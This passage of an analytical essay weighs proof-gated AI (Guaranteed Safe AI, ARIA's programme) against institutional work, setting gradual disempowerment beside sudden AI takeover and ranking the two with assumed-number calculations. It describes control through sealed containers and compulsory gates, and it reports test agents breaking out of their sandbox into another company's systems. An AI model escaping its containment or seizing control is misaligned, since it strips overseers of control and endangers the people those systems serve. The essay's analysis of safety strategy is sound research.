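Experts in one field, mathematics, responded to machine-checked proofs by asking for more human effort. But mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and most would regard a proof that nobody understands as unfinished. A housing office wants correct payments, and if a proof guarantees those, the office has no similar professional reason to keep people who understand them. The group's recommendations also record what mathematicians think should happen, and it will take years to see whether journals and universities keep paying people to do this work.

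The episode also shows that experts can have little say over how others pursue their subject even when the theorems are correct, and checking proofs in Lean can't reveal this. The same group of experts asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI followed several of the group's recommendations about how to publish, and says it is working to release the model. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company plans to keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics.

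Neither case shows that proofs increase delegation. The software company replaced reviewers without using proofs, and the mathematicians have proofs but have not yet had time to replace anyone.

### Compulsory and optional gates

Whether proofs speed up delegation may depend mostly on whether the gate is compulsory. A compulsory gate blocks any AI output that nobody can prove safe, which with present methods includes most of the work people do for a living.

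Dalrymple described to Labenz how restrictive a strict version would be. The operators would keep a superintelligent system in a sealed container and give it only problems with one correct answer. To design a mask, for example, they would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty ranked tie-breakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design was best. The system would have to prove that its answer was the unique best one. It could then only give that answer or refuse, so it could not slip in anything else. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same point by stating that the system's choice carries at most one bit of information.

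Such a gate would also protect human influence to some degree, because people would have to settle every question of taste and priority before the machine began. Dalrymple thinks tasks of this kind produce about 5 to 12 percent of GDP. If the law limited superintelligent systems to these tasks, weaker AI systems might still take over much of the rest of the economy, but people would delegate more slowly than they would without the gate.

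An optional gate would speed up delegation, because organisations would go on using unverified AI wherever they already trust it, and proofs would let them use AI in fields where they don't. If this inference is right, the change in ARIA's programme matters a great deal for gradual disempowerment. In 2024 the programme aimed at a world in which powerful AI needed a proof to act, and now it is building tools that anyone may use. The same tools could slow delegation if proofs were required but speed it up if they were optional.

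The programme intends its tools to support people as well as replace them. ARIA said in 2025 that it wanted a toolkit for high-quality human oversight of long AI research projects, and under the 2026 thesis it funds work to help people find hidden assumptions in a specification. A small team with such tools might understand more of what a large group of AI agents was doing than a bigger team does now, but fewer people would be involved.

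### What proofs could do for human influence

Defenders of proof-gating can also point to indirect ways in which proofs might help people keep their influence.

The public could write the specifications. Ammann wants methods that let different groups deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and formal bargaining rules to combine what they want. ARIA's *Funded projects* records a call for economists, lawyers and political scientists to work on making the technology governable in this way. Suppose an assembly of residents wrote the rules for housing support. A gate would prevent the office from quietly departing from those rules, as a tired or hostile caseworker might, so the residents' decision would have more effect than it does today. This strengthens explicit control, but it doesn't stop the government from needing its residents less. A government that no longer needed them could stop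 convening the assembly, and the gate would enforce whatever rules replaced theirs.

Proofs could also support agreements between rivals who don't trust each other. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of proving that a computing centre has not used more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. A zero-knowledge proof would establish this without revealing anything else about the training. Two companies that had promised to limit automation might use the same technique to show that their registered numbers were within the limit, without opening their files to each other. That would raise the chance of catching a cheat, and so give both companies more reason to keep their promises.

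Ammann points out that outsiders need a good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system actually in use, and that the proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than either of these. Dalrymple thinks the United States and China could still agree to restrict access to dangerous capabilities, because both could go on competing, but that an agreement to slow down is out of reach. A limit on delegation looks more like an agreement to slow down, since each side would give up growth.

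The most practical benefit is secure infrastructure, because verified software would make a sudden takeover harder. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The need for such security is clear from an incident in July 2026, when, ETV Bharat reports, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

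Proof-gating is worth more to someone who expects gradual disempowerment, because the gradual process may make a sudden takeover easier. A misaligned system could take control more easily if AI already ran the power grid and few people could operate it by hand. Duvenaud expects events to happen in this order.

Finally, proofs could enforce a limit on delegation, as with the shared register of human decisions, but the benefit would come as much from the institutions that adopt and inspect the limit as from the proofs.

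### Ranking proofs against institutional work

A calculation with assumed numbers helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the risk of gradual disempowerment is 40 percent and the risk of a sudden takeover is 10 percent. Treat them as equally bad and, for now, as separate. A funder can afford one of two projects:

- Proof-gating removes a fifth of the takeover risk, which falls from 10 to 8 percent. The gain is 2 percentage points.
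- Institutional work, such as keeping trained caseworkers and independent courts, removes a twentieth of the disempowerment risk, which falls from 40 to 38 percent. The gain is also 2 points.

The institutional work removes a quarter as large a share of its target risk as the proofs remove of theirs, but its target risk is four times as large. Someone who ignored gradual disempowerment would see no benefit in the institutional work and would fund the proofs.

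Now suppose that proof-gating also speeds delegation and so raises the disempowerment risk by a twentieth, from 40 to 42 percent. Its whole gain disappears. More generally, if proofs remove a share *a* of the takeover risk and raise the disempowerment risk by a share *b*, then

net gain = 10*a* − 40*b* percentage points.

This is zero when *b* is a quarter of *a*. A fairly small side effect is therefore enough to cancel a large direct benefit.

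The next table shows proof-gating's lead over institutional work when one assumption changes at a time. A negative number means institutional work is better.

| Assumption changed | From | To | Lead of proof-gating, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk (10%) | 5% | 20% | −1 to +2 |
| Share of takeover risk that proofs remove (20%) | 10% | 30% | −1 to +1 |
| Disempowerment risk (40%) | 60% | 20% | −1 to +1 |
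| Share of disempowerment risk that institutional work removes (5%) | 10% | 2.5% | −2 to +1 |
| Effect of proofs on disempowerment risk (none) | a tenth higher | a tenth lower | −4 to +4 |

The ranking depends most on the assumed effect of proofs on disempowerment. Even if the range were only a twentieth in each direction, the lead would run from −2 to +2, still the widest spread in the table. All the ranges are matters of judgment, but this assumption differs from the others because people don't know whether the effect is good or bad. Most would agree that verified software makes a takeover somewhat less likely, though they disagree about how much. The effect on disempowerment might be near the bottom of the table's range if the gate is compulsory and near the top if it is optional.

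The effectiveness of institutional work could matter as much if it were much higher than assumed. If institutional work removed a fifth of the disempowerment risk, it would gain 8 points and be much more valuable than proof-gating. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan, which suggests a lower figure for now. If it removed 1 percent of the risk, it would gain only 0.4 points, and proof-gating would be more valuable unless proof-gating raised the disempowerment risk by more than 4 percent.

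Letting the two risks interact changes less than one might expect. Suppose a takeover is twice as likely in a society that is losing its influence as in one that isn't. If the overall takeover risk is 10 percent, it is about 14 percent in the first society and 7 percent in the second. Someone who thought gradual disempowerment impossible would start from 7 percent and credit proof-gating with reducing the risk by 1.4 percentage points. Taking disempowerment seriously raises that reduction to 2 points. This threat model can therefore make proofs more valuable and still lower their rank, because work on preventing disempowerment, which had seemed worthless, may now rank above them.

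The calculation also assumes that disempowerment is as bad as a takeover. If it were half as bad, institutional work would be worth half as much, and proofs could raise the disempowerment risk by a tenth before their gain disappeared. Dalrymple thinks disempowerment is inevitable and may be harmless, so on his view this kind of institutional work would gain nothing. He also puts the total chance of doom below 5 percent. Even if that were all takeover risk and proofs removed a fifth of it, they would gain less than 1 percentage point. He would still rank proofs first, but his reasons should not reassure someone who wants people to stay in charge.

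Public agencies could learn more about the most important number at modest cost. A government about to introduce verified decisions could start in randomly chosen offices a year before the rest. Researchers could then compare how many staff in each office still review cases, how often they overrule the system, and how well they decide a sample of claims without it.
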